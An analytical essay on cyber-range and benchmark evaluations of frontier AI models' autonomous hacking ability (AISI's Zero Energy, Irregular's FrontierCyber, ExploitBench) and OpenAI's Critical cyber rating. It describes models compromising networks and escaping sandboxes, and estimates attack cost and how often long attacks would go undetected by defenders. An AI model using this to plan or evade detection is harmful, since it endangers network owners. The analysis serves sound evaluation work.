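Differences in difficulty between steps matter because a single hard step limits the whole attack. If a model has a 99% chance of completing each of 31 steps but only a 10% chance of completing the remaining one, it finishes the attack 7% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 96%, and if every step had that rate, it would finish 29% of the time.

Differences between runs have the opposite effect. A model may understand the network well in one run and misread it from the start in another, so its successful steps cluster in the same runs. If it has a 99% chance of completing each step in half its runs and an 81% chance in the other half, the average is 90%, but it finishes 36% of the time. It would finish only 3% of the time if the chance were 90% in every run.

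A model can also retry a failed step. Suppose each try works half the time. With up to three tries at each step, the model completes a step 87.5% of the time and the whole attack 1% of the time. With up to five tries, those figures rise to 97% and 36%. This may partly explain why a larger token budget helps so much on long attacks, although a model that repeats the same mistake gains little from extra tries.

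A model's step count could also understate its progress, because a model that finds a shortcut may complete the attack without some of the listed steps.

The formula therefore helps explain why completions can appear suddenly, but it can forecast them only roughly. To use it for a forecast, an evaluator would need the success rate at each step among runs that reached that step. Evaluators could approximate these rates from AISI's milestones if AISI published how many runs stopped at each one.

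A completion rate of 3% may be enough for an attacker who can restart unnoticed. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At that price, a model that finished 3% of its runs would cost about $40 in tokens per completed attack.

### Did the scoring create the jump?

One explanation of sudden jumps in AI capability is all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit until every part of a task works. On this view, partial credit would show smooth progress.

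The results on The Last Ones fit this explanation quite well. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8, then to 16 with a larger budget and 22 with a newer model, while full completions rose from none to three in ten attempts. The step averages don't suggest that Mythos Preview gained a completely new ability in April.

A constant success rate per step fits Cooling Tower badly. An average of 1.3 steps out of 7 implies a success rate of about 57% per step and a completion rate of 2%, which puts the chance of three or more completions in ten runs below 0.1%. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed the range in three of ten runs only a few months after the study's most recent models came out. Partial credit predicted this poorly, perhaps because one early obstacle in the ordinary IT sections kept models from reaching later steps they could have completed.

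The smooth curve also depends on how the range's designers defined a step. The best run in the study looks much less advanced when measured in expert hours instead of steps. Improvement in the per-step success rate can look gradual or dramatic, depending on whether an evaluator plots successes or failures. Raising that rate from 90% to 98% is an increase of less than a tenth, but it cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2%.

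Whether a jump in completions comes from the scoring rule makes little difference for judging danger, because the harm also has a threshold. An attacker takes over a network only if the attack reaches that stage, although one who stops earlier may still have stolen something. The scoring-rule explanation matters more for forecasting, because it implies that evaluators can see a jump coming if they measure the right intermediate steps.

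### Zero Energy

The Decoder reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, so the range had little room left to measure improvement. AISI had been building harder ranges. On 1 December, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a range that had taken five months to design, build and secure.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model starts without login credentials and has to recover a stored form of the main administrator's password for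 the research section. It is given the goal but no hints about how to reach it, and it has no internet access.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, which makes it more realistic but harder to score. AISI could list 32 steps for The Last Ones because its designers knew the route. Without a known route, an evaluator can give partial credit for reaching particular parts of the network but cannot say how many steps remain.

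Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Help Net Security give these results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure problem cut short. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes the problem as unrelated to the test, so excluding the run is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would moderately reduce the lower 95% bound on the model's success rate, from 76% (11 of 11) to 66% (11 of 12). For GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, the bound is 78%.

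Both Astra models solved every completed run, so we can't use the solve rate to tell which is better at this task. We can still compare them on time and cost, where GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast and about 60% cheaper.

The solve rate would have been much lower with a smaller token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. Its fastest run cost about $50. If cost was roughly proportional to tokens, that run used about 22 million. With the 10-million-token limit that AISI used to compare older models on The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored 0 of 12.

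Even with all-or-nothing scoring, a minor improvement can't produce a change this large. Suppose the attack has ten equally difficult stages and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all twelve attempts. The upper 95% bound on its completion rate would be 22%, which corresponds to a success rate of 86% per stage. The lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra is 78%, which corresponds to 97.5% per stage. These bounds make the gap about as small as the data plausibly allow, and the failure rate per stage still falls almost sixfold, from 14% to 2.5%.

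AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the defences, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This suggests the models had gained new abilities as well as becoming more reliable, though it is hard to know how much of this behaviour earlier models would have shown on a range that required it.

### An easier start and nobody watching

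The biggest problem with the test was that the range's router was misconfigured. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but the mistake let them reach protected internal services without doing so. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker is already partly inside. It plans to fix the fault and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

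The 12 of 12 result is therefore a success rate for the later part of the intended attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra could complete the skipped part in half its attempts, it would finish the whole attack about half the time. The mistake also qualifies the claim that the range had no planted route, because the designers accidentally left the models an opening.

Several other conditions favoured the models:

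- The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections for passwords and other credentials because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- AISI had disabled the models' own cyber safeguards, so the public versions might refuse the task.

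The absence of a security team matters most for long attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give defenders a long time to notice it. If a security team had a 10% chance of detecting and stopping the model in each hour, an attack of that length would go undetected 20% of the time. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go undetected only 1% of the time. The newer model's speed could therefore give it an advantage against defended networks, even though the two models' solve rates here are identical.

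In other respects, a real network might be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected systems that many companies keep running. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the range may be more secure than many live company networks. But the range was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result may not show whether their networks would be easier or harder to attack.

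Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result should not be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because the stronger claims would require success against active defenders, while compromising some company networks requires only that those networks be weaker than Zero Energy.

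These conditions matter less for the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same version of the range, it also had the easier start and no defenders, and it still failed.

### What had GPT-5.6 Sol's zero shown?

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that it was unlikely to complete Zero Energy reliably with the harness and budget AISI gave it. The upper bound on its success rate depends on the number of attempts, which Help Net Security's account doesn't give. At 95% confidence, the bound would be 22% after twelve failures and 45% after five.

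The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is much clearer than GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only two attempts and failed both, Fisher's exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.011 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12. Two failures would therefore be enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this task, but on their own they would be compatible with a 75% success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

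AISI described Zero Energy as a network with no known attack path, so a solve rate of zero might have meant that no path existed. The Astra models' successes showed that the range was solvable as AISI ran it, but not that the intended version, without the router mistake, would be.

The zero also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to success. It may never have got beyond the first protected system, or it may have reached the research section and needed only a larger budget. To tell which, readers would need to know which parts of the network it reached and how many of its attempts hit a limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores at widely different budgets and comparing successive models at the same budgets. For a cyber range without numbered steps, that would mean plotting the share of runs that had reached each part of the network against tokens used.

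### Was there any warning?

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, and that progress still exceeded them.

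No model had completed The Last Ones before April, but by July models nearly completed it on average, so a range that looked difficult in spring could not be expected to stay difficult for long. But once GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the maximum score, the range could no longer show how well that model or its successor would do against stronger defences.

Irregular's long attack scenarios could still measure the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol could already complete some of them when it failed Zero Energy. A report published before AISI's result showed that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on them was more than twice as high. This was probably the best public sign that a model might soon complete Zero Energy.

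But Irregular also wrote in the same report that GPT-6 Astra's observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which would have reassured someone trying to predict the result. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The two findings need not conflict, because Irregular and AISI tested different targets, and AISI's range contained the router mistake and had some protections switched off. Still, saying that the model cannot attack hardened targets was too broad to predict its performance on Zero Energy.

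Broader measures of AI progress might also have helped. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, evaluators should expect better hacking when a model gets much better at long programming tasks, even before they have a suitable cyber test. But AISI could not have used this to predict which model would solve Zero Energy first.

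The test came too late to serve as a warning about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model about five months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, and AISI published the Zero Energy results almost three months after the release.

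## FrontierCyber: low success rates against real systems

AISI built Zero Energy without planting a route to the goal, so nobody knew whether a model could solve it until one did. The same is true of each of the roughly two hundred challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, which tests models on real phones, databases and other products with no planted flaws. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than one challenge in ten. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had solved more than a third, and OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the top level in its risk framework.

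### A fixed goal on a real product

According to Help Net Security, Irregular spent six months building FrontierCyber and published the design in June 2026. It defines each challenge by an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the product under attack, such as a current phone, a database server or a program that processes images. The objective is the result the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file or running its own code on the target. The configuration sets the starting position, tools, information and budget. A model might start as an ordinary app on a phone or as another machine on the same network as the target.

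As in a CTF, finding a hidden flag proves success, so Irregular can verify a solve automatically even without an intended solution to compare it with.

The result applies only to the exact configuration tested. Irregular notes that installing one default app or turning on one service can create or remove a possible attack. A model that fails a challenge might therefore still be able to attack the same phone with different apps installed.

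A solved challenge doesn't always mean the model discovered a new flaw either. Some challenges use an older version of a product with a published flaw, and the model has to turn that flaw into a working attack. Irregular labels these challenges separately because they test a different skill, but its totals for each model combine them with the rest.

### Predicting difficulty without a solution

Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands, Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, before any model attempts them. It estimates difficulty using factors that include the product's history, the likely number of steps, how much code the model can read, what access it starts with and how strong the product's defences are. For a phone or other device, Irregular first scores the most similar software it can, such as a browser if the attack arrives through a web link. It then multiplies that score by factors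 for the route in, the objective and the device's settings.

Irregular places markers in the target to record partial progress. In one example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone, then asks the model to attack the phone through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective.

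After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with what the models did. Experts review the full and partial solutions, with help from an AI scoring agent that Irregular calibrates against expert grades. A challenge that looked Hard may turn out to need only a simple trick. Irregular warns that any single prediction can be wrong and that readers should judge a model by its results across the whole suite.

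Irregular's reports on OpenAI's models give solve rates by predicted difficulty band and count only full solutions. Readers therefore don't see how recalibration changed the difficulty ratings or how often a model found a real flaw but failed to finish the attack.

### July: 19 of 197

OpenAI published the counts behind Irregular's July results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5:

| Predicted band | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
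|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Total | 11 of 205 (5.4%) | 19 of 197 (9.6%) |

The totals differ because some devices were not available for every run. Neither company states the number of attempts per challenge, so these rates probably count a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

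GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was almost twice GPT-5.5's, but with so few solves the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.13). Irregular described GPT-5.6 Sol as only slightly stronger, and the model's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

The flaws were serious. The model found a way for someone with a read-only account on a widely used database server to take control of the database. Irregular estimates that this would typically take an experienced practitioner several days. The model also found that a malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files on several current phone models from a major vendor, with the latest security updates installed. Irregular reported all the flaws to the people responsible for the products.

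### Why a low rate can hide a serious capability

A solve rate counts every challenge equally, but some flaws can enable far more harm than others. Suppose one of a model's 19 solves involves a flaw in a phone with 100 million users, and the other 18 involve flaws in programs with 10,000 users each. Those 18 solves would account for less than 0.2% of the people at risk. A model that solved only the phone challenge would be almost as dangerous as the first model, with a solve rate of 0.5%.

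Attackers can also choose their targets. The 9.6% matters less to a criminal who would accept any popular product than to one who wants to break into a particular product, where the model will probably fail. The first criminal needs only one success, though the failed attempts use up time and tokens. A flaw the model finds also remains useful until the vendor fixes it and users install the fix.

But a solve can be less serious than it sounds. The database attack required an account, and the phone attack required the victim to install a malicious app. In September, Astra found a flaw in a browser's scripting engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the part of the browser that normally contains such an attack, so a complete attack would have needed another flaw.

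The solve rate and the severity of the flaws found can also change separately. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher solve rate than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Irregular concluded that these findings reflected an existing capability rather than a new threshold. The list of flaws a model found is more useful for judging the worst that someone could do with it than the solve rate, which helps with comparing models across many targets.

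### September: 86 of 226

In September, Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot:

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The percentages and totals fit a split of 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard challenges, though they also fit other splits. With the 43/107/69 split, Astra solved 27 Easy challenges to GPT-5.6 Sol's 6, 32 Medium to Sol's 16, and 27 Hard to Sol's 12.

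The overall gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 23 percentage points. If every result is independent, the gap has a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 31 points. Because both models attempted the same challenges, the actual standard error depends on how much their solves overlap. It would be 2.8 points if Astra solved everything GPT-5.6 Sol did, and 4.6 points if they solved entirely different challenges.

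Another reason to doubt independence is that Irregular sets several objectives on the same kind of system, so one flaw in a phone might help with several challenges. If the challenges came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the standard error would rise to about 7 points. The gap would still be more than three times the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for Astra's lead.

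OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports Irregular's estimate that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged across all of Irregular's suites and assuming the same price per token. If that estimate includes the cost of failed attempts, the higher solve rate would explain much of the saving, since going from 15% to 38% at the same cost per attempt would cut the cost per solve by 60%. But Irregular also found that successful runs were much cheaper, so Astra probably needed fewer tokens as well.

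### Did the bands predict difficulty?

The predicted difficulty bands matched GPT-5.6 Sol's results poorly. In September, it did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Astra's solve rate was much higher on Easy challenges than on the others, but it was also higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. With about 70 to 110 challenges in each band, the difference between Astra's Medium and Hard rates could be chance, but there is no sign that the Hard challenges were harder than the Medium ones.

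FrontierCyber's Easy challenges are also harder than the label suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 5 of 44 in July, although it had solved every medium and hard task in Irregular's older Atomic Challenges at least once.

The prediction may fail because some products that look easy to attack contain no usable flaw. That can't be the whole explanation, because Astra solved 63% of the Easy band and GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, solved only 14%, so Sol missed solutions to about half the band. The Hard band may also contain many challenges with known flaws, and those challenges could be easier for models than the label suggests.

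These results weaken Irregular's idea that a model's capability is the highest difficulty it can reach. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all solved some Hard challenges and no Elite ones, so by that standard they would be equally capable. Their results differ only in how many challenges they solved.

The Elite results add little because seven failures still leave a 95% upper bound of 35% on the share of similar challenges that Astra would solve. Markers could show whether Astra found flaws in those targets without completing an attack or made no progress.

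### What would a perfect score be?

Some of these products may have no usable route to the objective, so the highest possible score on FrontierCyber is unknown and may be well below 100%.

Astra, a newer model, solved at least 52 of the 192 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in September, so at least those 52 were solvable. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on solvable challenges was therefore between 15%, if all 226 challenges are solvable, and 40%, if only the 86 that Astra solved are.

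Impossible challenges lower both models' scores by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio between them. Astra solved about 2.5 times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, however many were impossible. But the gap in percentage points depends on that number. If half the challenges were impossible, Astra would have solved 76% of the rest and GPT-5.6 Sol 30%, a gap of 46 points instead of 23.

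This will make saturation hard to recognise. If future models stop improving at 60%, they may have reached the limit of their ability, or they may have solved everything that can be solved. When someone publishes a flaw in a product version that Irregular tested, Irregular could return to the old snapshot and check whether exploiting that flaw would have solved the challenge. After a year or two, it would have a longer list of challenges that were definitely solvable when it tested them.

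### Why the scores from July and September are not a trend

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.6% of the challenges in July and 15% of a different set in September. Irregular's rule is that results can be compared only if they come from the same snapshot and the same date, so the higher figure does not show that the model improved.

One of Irregular's July cases shows how quickly a challenge can change. Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to run code outside a program's restricted environment. The program's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. The model noticed the change, worked out that it probably repaired a security flaw, and used the flaw against the installed version, which didn't yet have the fix. It got the flag about five hours after the fix appeared. If the test had started an hour earlier, the clue would not have existed when it began. Four days after the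 fix appeared, the developers released a version that included it, so the flaw would have been missing from a test of the newest version.

Between July and September, the challenge set grew from 197 to 226 challenges, while the number of Elite challenges fell from nine to seven. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was in the Hard band, where its success rate rose from 6% to 17%. Its Easy and Medium rates rose by only two or three points. Some of the added Hard challenges could have been easier than predicted, or challenges could have moved between bands, but Irregular does not explain the rise.

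Other conditions may have changed too:

- Some flaws may have become public, including those that Irregular reported after the July test. That could make a challenge easier if the target still had the flaw, or harder if the vendor had fixed it.
- Irregular may have used a better harness or a larger budget.
- OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models can come from later versions of those models. Irregular's September test may also have used a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol.
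- OpenAI states that the September tests had no public internet access. In July, the model could at least read very recent changes to one product's code. If access became more limited, this would probably have lowered the later score.

Chance may also have contributed. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.11 for the difference between 19 of 197 and 34 of 226, even assuming the two challenge sets were equally difficult. Irregular could better isolate the cause by publishing GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the challenges that appear in both snapshots.

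Mixing the snapshots would also exaggerate Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's September score is 28 points higher than Sol's July score, but the gap is 23 points when both models are compared on the same snapshot. About a fifth of the apparent improvement therefore doesn't come from the change of model.

The ratios within the two snapshots allow a rough comparison between them. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 1.8 times as large a share of challenges as GPT-5.5, and in September, Astra solved 2.5 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Astra's solve rate would be about 4.5 times GPT-5.5's on a common set of challenges. This estimate is very uncertain because the July ratio is based on only 30 solves and could be different on another mix of challenges.

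Even the September comparison has two weaknesses. Irregular says it used the same snapshot for both models, but doesn't say whether it ran them at the same time. Astra's training data may also cover flaws published after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, which could help it on challenges that use old product versions. Neither issue seems large enough to explain a 23-point lead, though either could have added to it.

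### Reporting only the best harness

Irregular's July figures are "best-harness" rates, meaning Irregular tried more than one harness and reported the rate for the one that performed best. This is sensible for judging danger.

Picking the best of several harnesses can also inflate the score slightly. Suppose three harnesses each have a true success rate of 10% on challenges like these, and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 197. Luck will make their scores differ by a couple of points, and the highest score will average nearly 12%. The effect is smaller when every harness attempts the same challenges, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together. But it would bias a comparison between two models if one had more harnesses to choose from.

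The best-harness rate can also understate what an attacker could do, because different harnesses may solve different challenges. If one harness solved 19 challenges and another solved 15, including 6 that the first had missed, an attacker with both could solve 25 of the 197, or 13%. Irregular could publish the result for each harness and the number of challenges solved by at least one, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of harness.

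### A perfect score on ExploitBench

At launch, OpenAI reported much higher scores for Astra on other cyber tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, except those for Sandbox Bench, which are in the system card:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | attack a browser's scripting engine through 41 known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
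| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | do the same with 20 newer flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | turn known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | analyse compiled programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | attack 22 pieces of software, almost all through unpublished flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% |

The 100% on ExploitBench and the 38% on FrontierCyber measure different work. On ExploitBench, the model gets a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it, and working copies of the software with and without the fix, so it only has to build the attack. On FrontierCyber, it usually has to find the flaw as well, and there may be no flaw to find.

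The scoring is also more generous. ExploitBench divides the route to a complete attack into 16 capabilities and gives the model five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt runs the attacker's code, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise it gets credit for every capability it showed in at least one attempt. The final score averages these results over the 41 flaws, so it is closer to the share of flaws solved at least once, plus partial credit, than to an average success rate across attempts.

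OpenAI also suspects contamination. On one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that instead. Recalling published flaws is a skill an attacker could use, but it makes the score a misleading measure of how well Astra works with an unfamiliar flaw.

OpenAI therefore built the newer version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39%, and OpenAI notes that 100% may be impossible because some of the flaws may not permit a full attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% is also too low, which OpenAI traced to a limit of 300 turns. The model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead from about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's score to about three times.

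Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearest on the harder tests. On ExploitBench, the lead could not exceed 21.5 points, because the maximum score is 100%. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.004).

### What OpenAI used to call Astra Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. A model at this level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, while a model at the lower High level needs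 them for deployment.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in July. As evidence against a Critical rating, it mainly cites an internal test called VulnLMP rather than the 9.6% on FrontierCyber. In VulnLMP, the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software. It found some credible ones and gained partial control in some cases, but never produced a complete working attack.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called this the first time any model had posed such a risk, but the designation applies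 only within OpenAI's own framework.

The September announcement cites ExploitBench, its newer version and two attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised. The attacks are the most direct evidence for the first condition. The experts could stop the model for safety reasons and check its results, but they couldn't give it ideas or tell it where to look. Astra had the targets' source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working on parts of the task).

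Astra's first target was a hardened browser. After 29 hours it had a complete attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that the version they had given it lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a previously unknown flaw and use it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

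OpenAI also lists Irregular's tests among its expert-led assessments, but those tests support the designation less directly. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges.

These findings can all be true, because the two verified successes were on different products from the seven failures. The conditions also differed. Astra had web access in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's, and OpenAI may have given it much more time and computing power. OpenAI does not say how Irregular would have rated the browser or the operating system, so we don't know whether they were easier than the Elite targets.

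The weak point in OpenAI's case is the word "many". The company writes that its experts supervised several of these long tests, but it describes only the two successes. Readers would need to know how many other products Astra failed on, if any. FrontierCyber, by contrast, gives the number of failures but includes no success against a fully hardened target.

OpenAI also retired VulnLMP before assessing Astra, replacing it with newer benchmarks and the expert-led attacks. Astra therefore has no published score on the test that had counted against a Critical rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's September comparison partly makes up for this because both models attempted the same challenges, and it supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. But it can't establish whether Astra crossed the Critical threshold, because a 38% solve rate doesn't show how many of the solved targets were critical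 or hardened.

Even so, two complete attacks on such heavily defended software are good evidence that Astra could succeed against other hardened products. In December, Help Net Security reported that Astra had also solved AISI's hardened range in every completed run, though without active defenders. OpenAI's decision looks reasonable on this evidence, especially because wrongly rating the model High would have meant weaker safeguards during development.

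OpenAI and Irregular could test why Astra failed the Elite challenges by repeating them with the source code, web access, subagents and running time it had in the expert-led attacks. If Astra then solved some, the test conditions would largely explain its earlier score of zero. If it still solved none, its Critical rating would stand, but we would know that some well-defended products had withstood the same kind of effort that broke the browser and the operating system.
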